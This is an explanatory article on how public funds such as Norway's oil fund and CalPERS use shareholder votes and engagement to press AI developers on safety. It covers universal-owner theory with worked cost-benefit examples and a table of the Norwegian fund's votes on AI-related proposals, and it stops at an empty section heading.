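# Shareholder voting and stewardship by public funds on AI safety

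## What public funds own and what a share lets them do

A public fund is an investment fund that a government owns or runs for its citizens or public employees. These funds hold shares in most of the world's large companies, including several that build advanced AI, and shares usually carry votes. Stewardship means using those votes, and the access to directors and managers that comes with a large holding, to influence how a company is run. Some investors now want public funds to use stewardship to address AI safety. Others think a fund that does this is neglecting its job or going beyond it.

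NBIM, the arm of Norway's central bank that manages the country's oil fund, says the fund owns an average of 1.5% of all listed companies. A state fund that owned 1% of a $2 trillion company training frontier AI models would have a stake worth $20 billion but only 1% of the votes, or less if the founders held dual-class shares, which give them extra votes. If the fund's managers concluded that the company tests its models too little before release, they could not order a test, inspect an unreleased model or dismiss the chief executive.

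### Who the public owners are

Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's own savings, often from oil or gas. Invest in Spain's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) counts 109 active funds, and the research firm Global SWF (2026) reports that their combined assets passed $15 trillion for the first time in 2025. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the largest. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reports that it was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026. Fortune (2026) put it at $2.3 trillion in August, with Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple as its biggest holdings. NBIM's *The investments* (2026) shows that 72% of the fund was in shares at mid-year, and that technology companies made up nearly a third of that portion. The fund aims to invest broadly, and this has given it large holdings in AI companies.

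Public employee pension funds invest to pay the pensions of teachers, police officers and other state workers. Together with sovereign wealth funds, they manage an estimated $36 trillion, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Pension funds manage most of this. The best-known American example is CalPERS, the California Public Employees' Retirement System. CalMatters' *CalPERS just had one of its best years in a decade* (2026) reports that the fund held about $556 billion in June 2025 and earned 14.8% over the next twelve months. When returns fall short, government agencies and their taxpayers have to make up the difference. Anyone who wants CalPERS to spend effort on AI safety has to consider those taxpayers, who have a more direct claim on its money than Norwegians have on the money in Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

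Citizen funds built from AI company stock exist only as proposals. The most ambitious is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a Senate bill (S. 4825). It would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a fund under a seven-member commission, and the fund would later pay money to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the government would also get voting rights and board seats with the shares, and that companies might challenge the law's constitutionality. Half of a single $2 trillion company would be worth more than two fifths of Norway's entire fund, and would give the government much more influence over the company than a 1% stake would.

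### Which AI developers a fund can buy

Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for years. Together with Nvidia, Apple, Broadcom and Micron, they made up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A pension fund that tracks the index owns shares in all of them, even if no one at the fund decided to invest in AI.

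Two more AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June. *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company raised $75 billion, ended its first day worth more than $2 trillion, and would join the Nasdaq 100 index on a fast track. Funds that track the index then have to buy its shares. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, followed on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

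OpenAI is not yet listed, so public funds cannot buy its shares on the stock market. It sent preliminary paperwork for a flotation to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing unfinished work on safety and alignment as one reason, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). Microsoft's shareholders have an indirect interest in OpenAI through Microsoft's large minority stake, but they have no vote at OpenAI.

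Some sovereign funds can negotiate a private purchase instead, and a good deal of state money reaches AI that way. The total depends on what is counted. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* gives a figure for 2025 alone, whereas Global SWF gives $21 billion from all state-owned investors over six years, presumably using a narrower definition. A private investor's rights depend on its contract, which may grant a board seat or very little. Norway's fund cannot buy private stakes in AI companies, since its portfolio consists of listed shares, bonds, property and renewable energy infrastructure.

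### The tools, from a letter to a sale

A shareholder who dislikes what a company does has seven main options. The table runs roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Tool | Who may use it | Does it bind the company? | Cost to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or meeting | Anyone may write; large holders get meetings | No | Staff time |
| Published expectation | Any investor | No | Research, and staff to follow up |
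| Shareholder proposal | Holders above a filing threshold | Mostly no in the US and Canada; yes in Japan and Australia | Little to file, more to campaign |
| Vote against a director | Any holder of voting shares | Depends on the company's election rules | Almost nothing beyond the analysis |
| Rival slate of directors | Holders who meet the nomination rules | Yes, if the candidates win | Often millions of dollars |
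| Lawsuit | Holders with a legal claim | Yes, if a court rules for them | Legal fees, often for years |
| Sale | Any holder, within its mandate | No | Trading costs, future returns and the vote |

Most stewardship takes place in meetings. NBIM held 2,058 of them with companies in the first half of 2026 and raised governance or sustainability at 43%. In a meeting, a fund can ask detailed questions that it can't put on a ballot, such as who signs off a model's release and what would stop them. But managers can agree and then change nothing, and outsiders may never learn what either side said. In the United States, a large investor now also has to be careful about how hard it presses management. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that SEC staff revised their guidance in February 2025, casting doubt on whether an investor who presses management can still use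 the short disclosure form meant for passive holders, and that many such investors changed how they engage. The disclosure rule applies only above 5% of a company's shares, so it doesn't affect our fund with 1%, but it often applies to the biggest index managers.

A fund that publishes its expectations makes the same request of thousands of companies at once. Publishing them also makes a later vote easier to justify, because a company cannot then say it had no warning. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey of early movers among asset owners and managers, covers investors' published expectations on AI, their voting language and their engagements.

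Votes on shareholder proposals can be advisory or binding. An advisory vote records what shareholders think. The board may lawfully ignore it even if 90% were in favour, although directors who do so invite opposition at their own next election. A binding vote takes effect by itself, usually by changing the company's articles of association or bylaws. According to NBIM's *Our voting* (2025), proposals in the United States and Canada are mostly advisory, while shareholders in Japan and Australia can only file binding ones. The United States accounts for 65% of the environmental and social proposals filed since 2020 at companies in which the fund holds shares. Shareholders there can file a proposal if they have held $2,000 of stock for three years, so the size of a public fund's stake gives it no special advantage in filing.

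A binding proposal can easily be a weaker instrument than a non-binding one, because investors who like the request may not want to write it into a company's constitution. NBIM gives this reason for rejecting some proposals it finds reasonable. More generally, it tries not to micromanage companies, and it sided with the board on 95% of the resolutions it voted on in the first half of 2025.

A vote against a director directs a fund's criticism at one person. NBIM treats it as a step to take when talks have failed, and uses it sparingly. Of 182 companies it had flagged in early 2025 for heightened risk of sustainability failings, it opposed board members at 24, in 21 cases over climate and in three over social risks. The effect on the director depends on the company's voting rules. Under plurality voting, which some American companies still use, an unopposed candidate wins with a single vote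 in favour. Under majority voting, a candidate who falls short normally has to offer a resignation, but the board can often decline it. Even if the director stays, most directors dislike being publicly rebuked by a large shareholder, and the vote costs a fund almost nothing.

An investor who wants to replace directors against the board's wishes has to nominate other candidates. Since 2022, American rules have put both sides' candidates on one voting card, so shareholders can choose from both. The rules also require the challenger to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, which is expensive because of the lawyers and mailings involved. Public funds seldom run such contests themselves. They matter more as voters in contests started by others, where 1% of the votes can decide a close race. If the founders control most of the votes, the other shareholders cannot outvote them.

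Shareholders can sue only over a legal wrong, and weak safety practice alone may not be one. They can sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring their duty of oversight, or sue the company for misleading investors, for instance by describing safety tests that nobody ran. American public pension funds often lead suits of the second kind. Both kinds usually come after the harm, so they are poorly suited to preventing it. Since 2025, Texas has also let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. If a company set the minimum at 3%, an owner of 1% would need other shareholders to join the suit.

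Selling comes last in the table because it ends the fund's relationship with the company, including its right to vote, though it may well exert less pressure than an awkward meeting. Another investor, perhaps one who cares less about safety, buys the shares, and the company keeps the same capital. A sale by a prominent state fund can still embarrass a company, and the threat of one can strengthen the fund's position in discussions.

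### AI safety and the other AI questions on the ballot

An AI safety measure here means a step that lowers the chance of serious harm from an AI system through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Examples include tests for dangerous capabilities before release, outside audits, protection of a model's weights against theft, prompt reporting of incidents, and a written rule for when to halt training. A fund can ask a company to disclose any of these without telling its engineers how to do the work.

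Many shareholder proposals about AI don't address safety. Zepralka and colleagues count 20 AI proposals at American companies in the 2026 season, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. Some concerned how a company uses AI, what ethical guidelines it follows or how its board oversees the technology. Others dealt with misinformation, data privacy, energy demand, military uses or the effect of automation on jobs. Energy demand, lost jobs and copyright are serious matters, but a company could resolve all three and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

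The line between AI safety proposals and other AI proposals is not always clear. Proposals on military uses often qualify because they raise questions of misuse and human control. Misinformation qualifies when the worry is deception on a scale that does serious harm, but hardly when the complaint is that a chatbot is politically biased. Privacy mostly falls outside, though a security flaw that lets an attacker take over an AI system is clearly a safety problem. Board oversight is harder to classify because it depends on what the board oversees. A committee that reviews the results of dangerous-capability tests is a safety measure, unlike one that reviews how the marketing department uses chatbots.

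No AI proposal had won a majority when Zepralka and colleagues wrote. Support in 2026 ranged from nothing to 26%, with a median of about 10%. These figures show that AI proposals in general do badly, but they are weak evidence of what shareholders think about safety, because so few of the proposals deal with safety alone. A fund that says it backed most AI proposals may have voted mainly for reports on electricity and jobs.

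### For and against

Supporters of stewardship argue first that it serves the funds' own interest. CalPERS's stated policy is that strong governance makes companies more likely to perform over the long term and to manage risk well. To supporters, an AI developer's poor control of its models looks like a governance failure that could be very expensive. The World Economic Forum and the research unit of CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension money, go further. They wrote in a report covered by the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer that large investors "can and should exercise the influence afforded by their capital" to promote responsible AI. Supporters add that public funds are unusually well placed to ask about safety because they invest for decades. The biggest are universal owners, which hold shares in nearly the whole market and so bear the harm one company does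 to others. The citizens behind the funds would also live with an AI disaster whatever happened to the share price. Supporters therefore consider it careless for a fund to own $20 billion of a company and never ask about its safety tests.

Opponents reply that the money belongs to pensioners and taxpayers, who never asked for it to be used to shape technology policy. Hester Peirce, a member of the SEC, wants better protection for investors whose resources go on proposals that do not aim to maximise a company's value. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump accused proxy advisers, the firms that recommend votes to investors, of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas". Fund staff who vote on tens of thousands of resolutions in six months are also unlikely to know whether a given test of a frontier model is any good, and a badly chosen demand could create paperwork without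 improving safety. Critics also argue that rules on dangerous technology should come from legislatures, which can bind every developer, listed or not, and whose members voters can remove. A government that owns shares in the companies it regulates may hesitate to pass a rule that lowers the value of those shares.

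## Why an owner of the whole market might want AI made safer

A company that releases an unsafe AI model may never pay for most of the damage. If criminals use the model to break into banks, the banks and their insurers bear the cost, and the developer's share price may hardly move. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. An investor who holds shares only in the developer can ignore it, but one who also holds shares in the banks and insurers loses money on those, and universal-owner theory is about this second kind of investor.

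Two American scholars, James Hawley and Andrew Williams, developed the theory after noticing that pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions had come to own more than half the shares of the 1,000 largest US corporations, a change they described in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997). In a later book, *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, they called these institutions universal owners and argued that such wide holdings force them to consider how one company's actions affect the rest of their portfolio. Hawley's *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* (2011) counted some sovereign wealth funds, including Norway's, as universal owners. It also claimed that the long-term interests of such owners largely coincide with those of the whole economy, which is the claim critics have mostly attacked.

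The legal scholar Madison Condon applied the argument to climate change in 2020. Condon reasoned that someone who owns both the oil companies and the businesses that floods and droughts damage "should be motivated to curtail those externalities at the source". *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) quotes this passage and then disputes it. Tallarita uses the term "portfolio primacy" for the resulting strategy, in which an investor maximises the value of the whole portfolio even at the expense of some companies in it.

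Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, put more weight on risk. A diversified fund avoids most of the risk specific to any one company, because gains at some companies offset losses at others. Diversification can't remove systematic risk, which affects nearly all companies at once. *Systematic Stewardship* concludes that asset managers serve their investors by backing, and sometimes starting, shareholder initiatives that reduce this risk. Gordon proposed targeting climate change, financial instability and social instability. He did not include AI, but an AI accident big enough to disrupt the economy would also be a systematic risk.

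Some public funds already reason this way. Tallarita reports that in 2017 the head of Japan's government pension fund said the fund's returns depended mainly on the market as a whole, and that it would hire social and environmental experts to try to improve those returns. NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025* states that the Norwegian fund's long-term return depends on sustainable economic, environmental and social development and on well-functioning markets.

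### When the fund comes out ahead

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company an amount *c*, after subtracting whatever the company itself saves through fewer accidents and lawsuits. The measure spares other companies an expected loss of *b*, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the fall in its probability. A fund owns a share *a* of the AI company and a share *m* of the rest of the market. It bears *a·c* of the cost and receives *m·b* of the benefit, so it gains when

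*m·b > a·c*

Suppose a fund owns 1.5% of every listed company, as Norway's does on average. A programme of testing and security would cost the AI company $10 billion. It would also lower by three percentage points the chance of an accident that would cost other companies $1 trillion, which makes *b* $30 billion. The fund would lose $150 million on its AI shares and gain $450 million on the rest, a net gain of $300 million. The table shows what happens if it holds more or less of the AI company and still owns 1.5% of everything else.

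| Share of the AI company | Fund's part of the cost | Fund's part of the benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $450 million | +$450 million |
| 1.5% | $150 million | $450 million | +$300 million |
| 3% | $300 million | $450 million | +$150 million |
| 4.5% | $450 million | $450 million | $0 |
| 6% | $600 million | $450 million | −$150 million |

The measure would hurt the fund only if it owned more than 4.5% of the AI company. The benefit is three times the cost, so the fund gains until its share of the company is three times its share of the rest of the market. In general, a fund gains as long as *a/m*, the ratio of those two shares, is smaller than *b/c*, the ratio of benefit to cost. The fund's size doesn't affect this, so a small pension fund with 0.01% of everything should want the same measure as Norway's fund, though it has much less at stake.

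A fund with no shares in the AI company gains the most, but it has no vote there. A founder with almost all of a fortune in the company has many votes but an *m* close to zero, so almost no benefit to other companies could make up for the cost. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) therefore treats universal ownership as part of a wider question about how ownership structure affects the harm companies do to one another.

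If a safety measure makes the AI company itself more valuable, *c* is negative and every shareholder should favour it, diversified or not. CalPERS's view that good governance pays is an argument of this kind. Tallarita makes the same distinction for climate, where a company that cuts emissions because it expects regulation is protecting its own profits. Universal-owner theory matters only for measures that cost the company more than they save it. For these, Gordon's emphasis on risk makes the condition a little easier to meet, because an investor who fears a market-wide crash might accept a measure whose expected benefit falls somewhat short of its cost, much as people buy insurance.

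### What public funds actually hold

A fund that tracks an index owns nearly the same percentage of each company in it, so *a* equals *m* and the fund gains from a measure whenever *b* is larger than *c*. This is true even though eight AI-related companies make up over 40% of the S&P 500, but their weight leaves less of the index to benefit from making them safer. If new safety requirements took 3% off the value of all eight, the index would lose 1.2%, and the remaining companies would have to gain 2% to make up for it. If the eight made up only 10% of the index, the others would have to gain only a third of one percent.

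Index owners also profit from the AI boom. The Norwegian fund returned 9.4% in the first half of 2026, and its technology shares returned 25.3%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* (2026). In *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), Norges Bank, the country's central bank, told the finance ministry that many of the largest companies in the fund's index depend on the same things, including the return on AI infrastructure, US technology regulation and access to advanced chips. A strict safety law could therefore hurt the fund by lowering the value of the same shares that a safety failure would.

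A fund's stake in one company can differ from its share of the whole market. At the end of June the Norwegian fund held about $1.24 billion of SpaceX, the owner of xAI, according to the magazine Chief Investment Officer. If SpaceX was still worth around $2 trillion, the fund owned 0.06% of it, compared with 1.5% of listed companies in general. On those figures, the fund would gain from a safety measure that cost SpaceX $10 billion if the measure saved other companies more than about $400 million. The fund would then have a strong financial reason to ask for the measure, but its small stake would give it very few votes to support the request.

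The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would create the opposite of a universal owner. Its fund would own half of certain AI companies and, at least at first, nothing else. A $10 billion safety measure would cost the fund $5 billion, and its accounts would show no gain from the accidents avoided. Citizens would still suffer from such accidents as customers, employees and patients, but the fund's portfolio would not reflect that harm, so someone would have to instruct its managers to consider it.

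### The case against relying on universal owners

Tallarita wrote about index funds and climate change, and some of the objections apply to AI more strongly than others. One concerns harm that falls outside listed companies. A large company can move its offices away from a rising sea, but that doesn't help the people who live on the coast. Similarly, a bank can buy protection against AI-assisted fraud while its customers keep losing their savings. If four fifths of the $30 billion in the example fell on households, governments and small firms, the fund would count only $6 billion of benefit against the $10 billion cost, and would do better without the measure.

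The gap is also geographic. In Tallarita's analysis of BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds, the companies held earned 8% of their revenues in India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, where 52% of the world's people live. Gordon replies that reducing systematic risk prevents damage to the entire economy and so protects employees and consumers as well as shareholders. That seems right for a disaster that stops the whole economy, but much less so for harm concentrated on people who own few shares and buy little from listed companies.

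Investors discount future gains, which is a bigger problem for climate than for AI because many people who worry about AI expect serious harm much sooner. Tallarita takes 7% a year as a typical stock market rate, compared with the 2% that many experts recommend for climate policy. At 7%, a fund that owns 1% of the economy would pay at most $55 million in 2023 for a measure worth $1 trillion in 2100. At 2%, it would pay about $2 billion. If the same $1 trillion benefit came in ten years, the fund would pay $5.1 billion at 7% and $8.2 billion at 2%. The higher rate would still lead the fund to underspend, but by a little over a third instead of 97%.

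Asset managers also run many funds whose interests differ. Tallarita simulated an emissions cut that lowered the value of oil companies by $1 trillion and raised the value of all others by $1.2 trillion. State Street's S&P 500 fund, with $411.5 billion in assets, gained $2.6 billion. Its energy fund was a sixteenth of the size but lost $4.2 billion, and State Street's funds in the sample lost money overall. When Tallarita assumed instead that large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones, most of the funds studied lost money. A manager with both a technology fund and a broad index fund would face a similar conflict over AI safety. This objection hardly applies to Norway's fund, which has a single portfolio and a single owner, but a pension fund that pays BlackRock or State Street to vote its shares may be affected by its manager's conflict.

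A manager whose pay or reputation depends on beating a benchmark has little reason to care about market-wide harm. If an AI disaster halves every share price, the benchmark falls by half too, and the manager has not underperformed. The Norwegian fund's mandate, for example, limits expected losses relative to the benchmark in a stressed year to 3.75 percentage points, according to NBIM's *Stress testing*. A crash that took the fund and the index down together would not breach that limit. The asset manager Federated Hermes argues in its *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) that both absolute and relative returns matter for universal owners. A finance ministry or pension board can therefore ask its managers what they did about market-wide risks, although it would struggle to measure the results.

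Free riding is harder to fix. If a fund with 1.5% of the market wins the $10 billion safety measure, other investors receive 98.5% of the shareholders' gain and pay nothing towards the campaign. The large fund stands to gain $300 million, so a $3 million campaign is worth its cost if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. A fund with 0.05% of the market would gain only $10 million and would need the campaign to raise the chance by 30 points, so it will sensibly wait for others to act. This suggests that the few largest public funds should lead, although political opponents will also target them first.

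AI developers can free ride as well. If one company delays a model for testing, its customers may move to a less careful rival. A universal owner gets some of the lost profit back, since it owns shares in the listed rivals, but the safety benefit may disappear. The owner could respond by asking every developer to take the same precautions, but this runs into objections to common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies.

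Even if the funds agreed, the AI company would still have to act. Tallarita estimates that companies in which insiders hold more than 5% of the shares make up two thirds of the value of the coal, oil and gas companies in a broad global index. Founders' extra votes pose the same obstacle in AI, and OpenAI is not listed. *Fiduciary Deadlock* (Tallarita, 2023) also argues that directors' duties to their own company clash with the duties of fund managers. A more encouraging commentary, *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), argues that Delaware directors may consider diversified investors' interests when setting strategy, although the courts will not make them do so.

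Tallarita's most serious worry is that people who expect investors to solve the problem will be less willing to support laws that would solve it. The columnist Matt Levine replied to an early draft that if policymakers do not want to fight climate change, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. Public funds can also ask for such laws. Andrus and Simpson, replying to Condon on behalf of CalPERS, describe using seats on regulators' advisory boards to argue for mandatory climate reporting. A rule that binds every developer removes much of the free riding, so a fund that takes universal-owner theory seriously should probably spend a good part of its effort on regulation.

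### Catastrophe and the numbers investors have

Universal-owner theory gives shareholders a reason to reduce even the worst AI risks, though some people conclude otherwise because a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation would leave no portfolio to protect. The Norwegian fund's shares were worth about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026. If that was 1.5% of all listed companies, the whole market was worth roughly $110 trillion. A measure that cut the chance of losing everything by one in a thousand would then be worth $110 billion to shareholders as a group and $1.7 billion to Norway's fund. This calculation counts only the lost value of the world's shares, so it greatly understates the harm to people. Share prices will also give little warning of such a disaster, because an investor who correctly foresaw it could not profit from the forecast.

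Investors have begun to describe AI as a risk to the whole market. *AI in your portfolio*, a guide for investors, calls many AI risks systemic and impossible to diversify away. It cites Majority Action, the shareholder group behind *AI Stewardship in Motion*. The group wants investors to make up for weak AI regulation by expecting better governance from companies. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, accepts that improving its own approach will not be enough to bring about the change needed by universal owners, whose holdings span the whole market. The pensions consultancy LCP advises funds to add AI to their risk registers, but acknowledges that most of its clients have little time for the subject. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that people working on AI governance pay little attention to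 what investors could do. It draws on 60 interviews and on roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries.

NBIM has estimated how much one kind of AI risk could cost the fund. In the "AI correction" scenario of its *Stress testing*, the fund's shares lose 53% of their value, its bonds gain 10% and the whole fund falls by 35%, or 7.4 trillion kroner. A repeat of the 2008–09 financial crisis would cost the same portfolio about 30%. The loss in the previous year's version of the AI scenario was 18%, according to Norges Bank, and the later version assumes a more concentrated market.

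NBIM's 35% loss comes from a scenario in which companies spend heavily on AI and the expected productivity gains fail to arrive, not from a failure of AI safety. Better testing would not prevent that, and a costly delay to new models could even help bring it about. NBIM also chooses its scenarios by weighing probability against severity, so it leaves out some catastrophes it considers very unlikely. The figure is still useful as a measure of scale. If a serious AI accident could set off a crash of the same size, reducing the probability of such a crash by one percentage point would be worth about 74 billion kroner to the fund.

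The Congressional Research Service reports that AI coding tools reduced revenue at some software companies, and that investors sold shares in those companies in waves in 2026. A universal owner would have lost money on those companies while gaining on AI developers. But the losses came from competition, which safety measures would not and probably should not prevent. As of July 2026, the Service had found no evidence of widespread disruption to employment, which might spread losses through the economy.

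None of this gives a value for *b*, the loss that a particular safety measure would spare other companies. To estimate it, a fund would need to model a specific incident, such as an AI-assisted attack on payment systems, and then judge how much a given test or security control reduces its probability. The first step resembles the stress tests that NBIM already runs, but the second requires technical knowledge that few investors have, and even AI developers would disagree about the answer.

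Norway's fund has few other ways to reduce its exposure. Norges Bank warned that diversification will not protect the fund from upheavals that hit many markets at once, and that the fund's size leaves it very little room to sell quickly in a crisis. The bank also advised against capping the weight of individual companies or sectors, partly because a cap could make the fund miss returns from the companies with the best prospects. It concluded that the fund must accept concentration risk as a feature of an index weighted by market value. Under universal-owner theory, an owner in that position should try to make the companies themselves less dangerous.

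## How Norway's fund and other public funds vote on AI

Norway's fund owns shares in about 7,200 companies and votes on some 110,000 resolutions a year, so its staff work from published rules. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Voting is one of our most important means of influence*, which gives these totals, the fund supports the board by default, announces each vote in advance and explains every vote against the board. Because the rules and votes are public, anyone can see how the fund's interest in safer AI affects its votes at a particular company.

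### How one vote came about

On 5 June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on proposal 11, an advisory proposal requesting a report on customer data. The report would examine how gaps in Alphabet's oversight might let governments use Google's services for surveillance, censorship, profiling or targeting (Nolan 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, supported it. Together they held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the $4.4 trillion company. If NBIM owned its usual 1.5%, its stake was thirty times as large. The proposal concerned misuse of AI by powerful customers, so it was closer to AI safety than most items on shareholder ballots.

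According to its report on 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has a mandate from the Norwegian finance ministry to earn the highest possible return at acceptable risk. Within that aim, it must follow international standards for responsible investing. NBIM's *Global voting guidelines* turn the mandate into rules for each kind of resolution. Under these rules, NBIM favours reasonable requests for information about material risks and opposes requests that dictate strategy or methods.

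Staff then put a shareholder proposal through three tests, which NBIM publishes as a flow chart:

1. Is the topic material for the company? If not, the fund votes against.
2. Does the proposal make unreasonable demands or try to impose a strategy? If so, the fund votes against.
3. Do the company's disclosure, performance or management appear inadequate in this area? If so, the fund votes for the proposal. Otherwise it votes against.

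For the third test, staff compare the company with its peers and with NBIM's published expectations, and draw on what they have heard in meetings. Portfolio managers also take part in decisions at the companies that matter most to the fund. In 2025 they did so at 613 companies, which made up 64% of the value of the fund's shares. The fund also has an outside proxy adviser, ISS, according to CIO's *NBIM Touts Governance, Activism Track Record in 2024*.

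Proposal 11 passed all three tests, and Norges Bank Investment Management voted for it against the board's advice. At the same meeting, it voted to re-elect all ten directors, opposed executive pay and supported a plan to give every share one vote.

Since 2021 NBIM has published its intended votes five days before each meeting when possible. It does not coordinate its votes with other investors, so it supported Zevin's proposal without joining the coalition. It earns money by lending shares but cannot vote the ones it has lent, so it always keeps back part of each holding to vote at every meeting. It can also restrict lending before an important vote.

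### What the fund expects of boards

NBIM published its expectations on AI in 2023 in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Nicolai Tangen, its chief executive, and Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance and compliance officer. They hold the board accountable for how a company develops and uses AI, and want it to have expertise in proportion to the company's risks and to oversee a written AI policy. A company should be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its systems, and should give auditors or regulators enough information to verify them. Its risk management should cover harm to society, keep systems under effective human control and add further controls where a system could do especially severe harm. Tangen and Ihenacho also want AI systems and risk processes to be "independently verified and regularly audited over time".

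That last expectation is the most useful for AI safety. The paper does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, theft of model weights, incident reporting or rules for halting training. A developer could meet much of it with a policy, a committee and a competent audit department. Tangen and Ihenacho wrote that their view would probably evolve, but *AI Stewardship in Motion* still quoted the 2023 text as the fund's position in February 2026.

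NBIM sent its view to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. In an interview reported in Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024), NBIM's governance chief said that boards still had a lot to learn. She wanted directors as a group, without every board having to appoint an AI expert, to know what the company's AI policy is, whether its uses of AI are high-risk and where customers encounter AI. These are good questions for a bank or a retailer, but the directors of a company that trains frontier models need harder ones, such as which test result would stop a release.

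It is difficult to tell how often Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) asks anything of this kind, because it has no separate category for AI when it counts company meetings by governance or sustainability topic. Of the 3,198 meetings it reports for 2025, 422 covered climate change, 84 human rights and 16 data privacy. In the 2023 paper, NBIM also argues that the fund would benefit from comprehensive AI regulation and promises to support it. It answered 34 public consultations in 2025, but the subjects it lists are corporate reporting, corporate governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature disclosure.

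### Twenty-one votes at five companies

The table shows how the fund voted on proposals about AI or closely related matters, such as data centres and human rights, at six meetings between December 2024 and June 2026. The last column shortens NBIM's standard explanations for its votes. "Disclosure falls short" means NBIM cited its rule on supporting well-founded requests for better reporting. "No significant gap" means NBIM thought the company's management or reporting of the risk was already good enough.

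| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | AI-generated misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Operating in countries with human rights concerns | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Sources of AI training data | Against | No significant gap |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Weapons development | Against | No significant gap |
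| Microsoft, 2024 | AI tools for oil and gas production | Against | Not material |
| Amazon, 2025 | Outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | Against | No significant gap |
| Amazon, 2025 | Use of external data in AI products | Against | No significant gap |
| Amazon, 2025 | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No significant gap |
| Amazon, 2026 | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No significant gap |
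| Meta, 2026 | Data protection in AI chatbots | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Meta, 2026 | Human rights due diligence | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Meta, 2026 | Use of external data in AI products | Against | No significant gap |
| Meta, 2026 | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No significant gap |
| Palantir, 2026 | Outside assessment of human rights due diligence | For | Disclosure falls short |
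| Palantir, 2026 | Human rights impact assessment | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Customer data and government use (proposal 11) | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | No significant gap |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Use of external data in AI products | Against | No significant gap |
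| Alphabet, 2026 | Energy demand from AI | Against | No significant gap |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Water use and AI | Against | No significant gap |

The fund supported eight of the 21 proposals, including three of the twelve with AI in the title: two on misinformation and one on chatbots and privacy. It voted against the proposal on AI training data at all four companies that received one, and against every proposal on data centres, energy or water. Copyright and electricity are not safety questions, so those votes are weak evidence of how it would vote on safety. None of the 21 titles mentions testing models before release or protecting their weights.

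NBIM based twelve of its thirteen refusals on the third test, whether there is a gap in the company's existing work. It rejected none of these proposals as too prescriptive. Modest wording therefore isn't enough, and the filer also has to show that such a gap exists.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) explained all eight votes in favour with the same paragraph, which gives the rule it applied but not what was missing from each company's reporting. Its explanations for votes against are no more informative. In 2025 it rejected the proposal on Amazon's data centres because it saw no significant gap. A year later it rejected a proposal with the same title and gave the same standard paragraph, so a reader cannot tell what it had looked at in either year.

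The Amazon vote on board oversight is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. The proposal asked for an outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks, and the paper calls for independent verification of AI risk processes. NBIM may have thought Amazon's own arrangements were sufficient, but it published nothing that would let an outsider check. It supported an outside assessment on misinformation at Alphabet, so it does not object to such assessments in general.

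The fund did not use its votes on directors to object to AI practices at any of these six meetings. Its guidelines allow it to oppose directors after material failures in overseeing social risks, and it did so at seven companies in 2025. At the meetings covered here, it declined to support two directors for reasons unrelated to AI. Norges Bank Investment Management opposed Satya Nadella at Microsoft because he is both chair and chief executive, and withheld its vote from John Elkann at Meta over concerns about how much time he could give to the job.

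### Is the fund becoming political?

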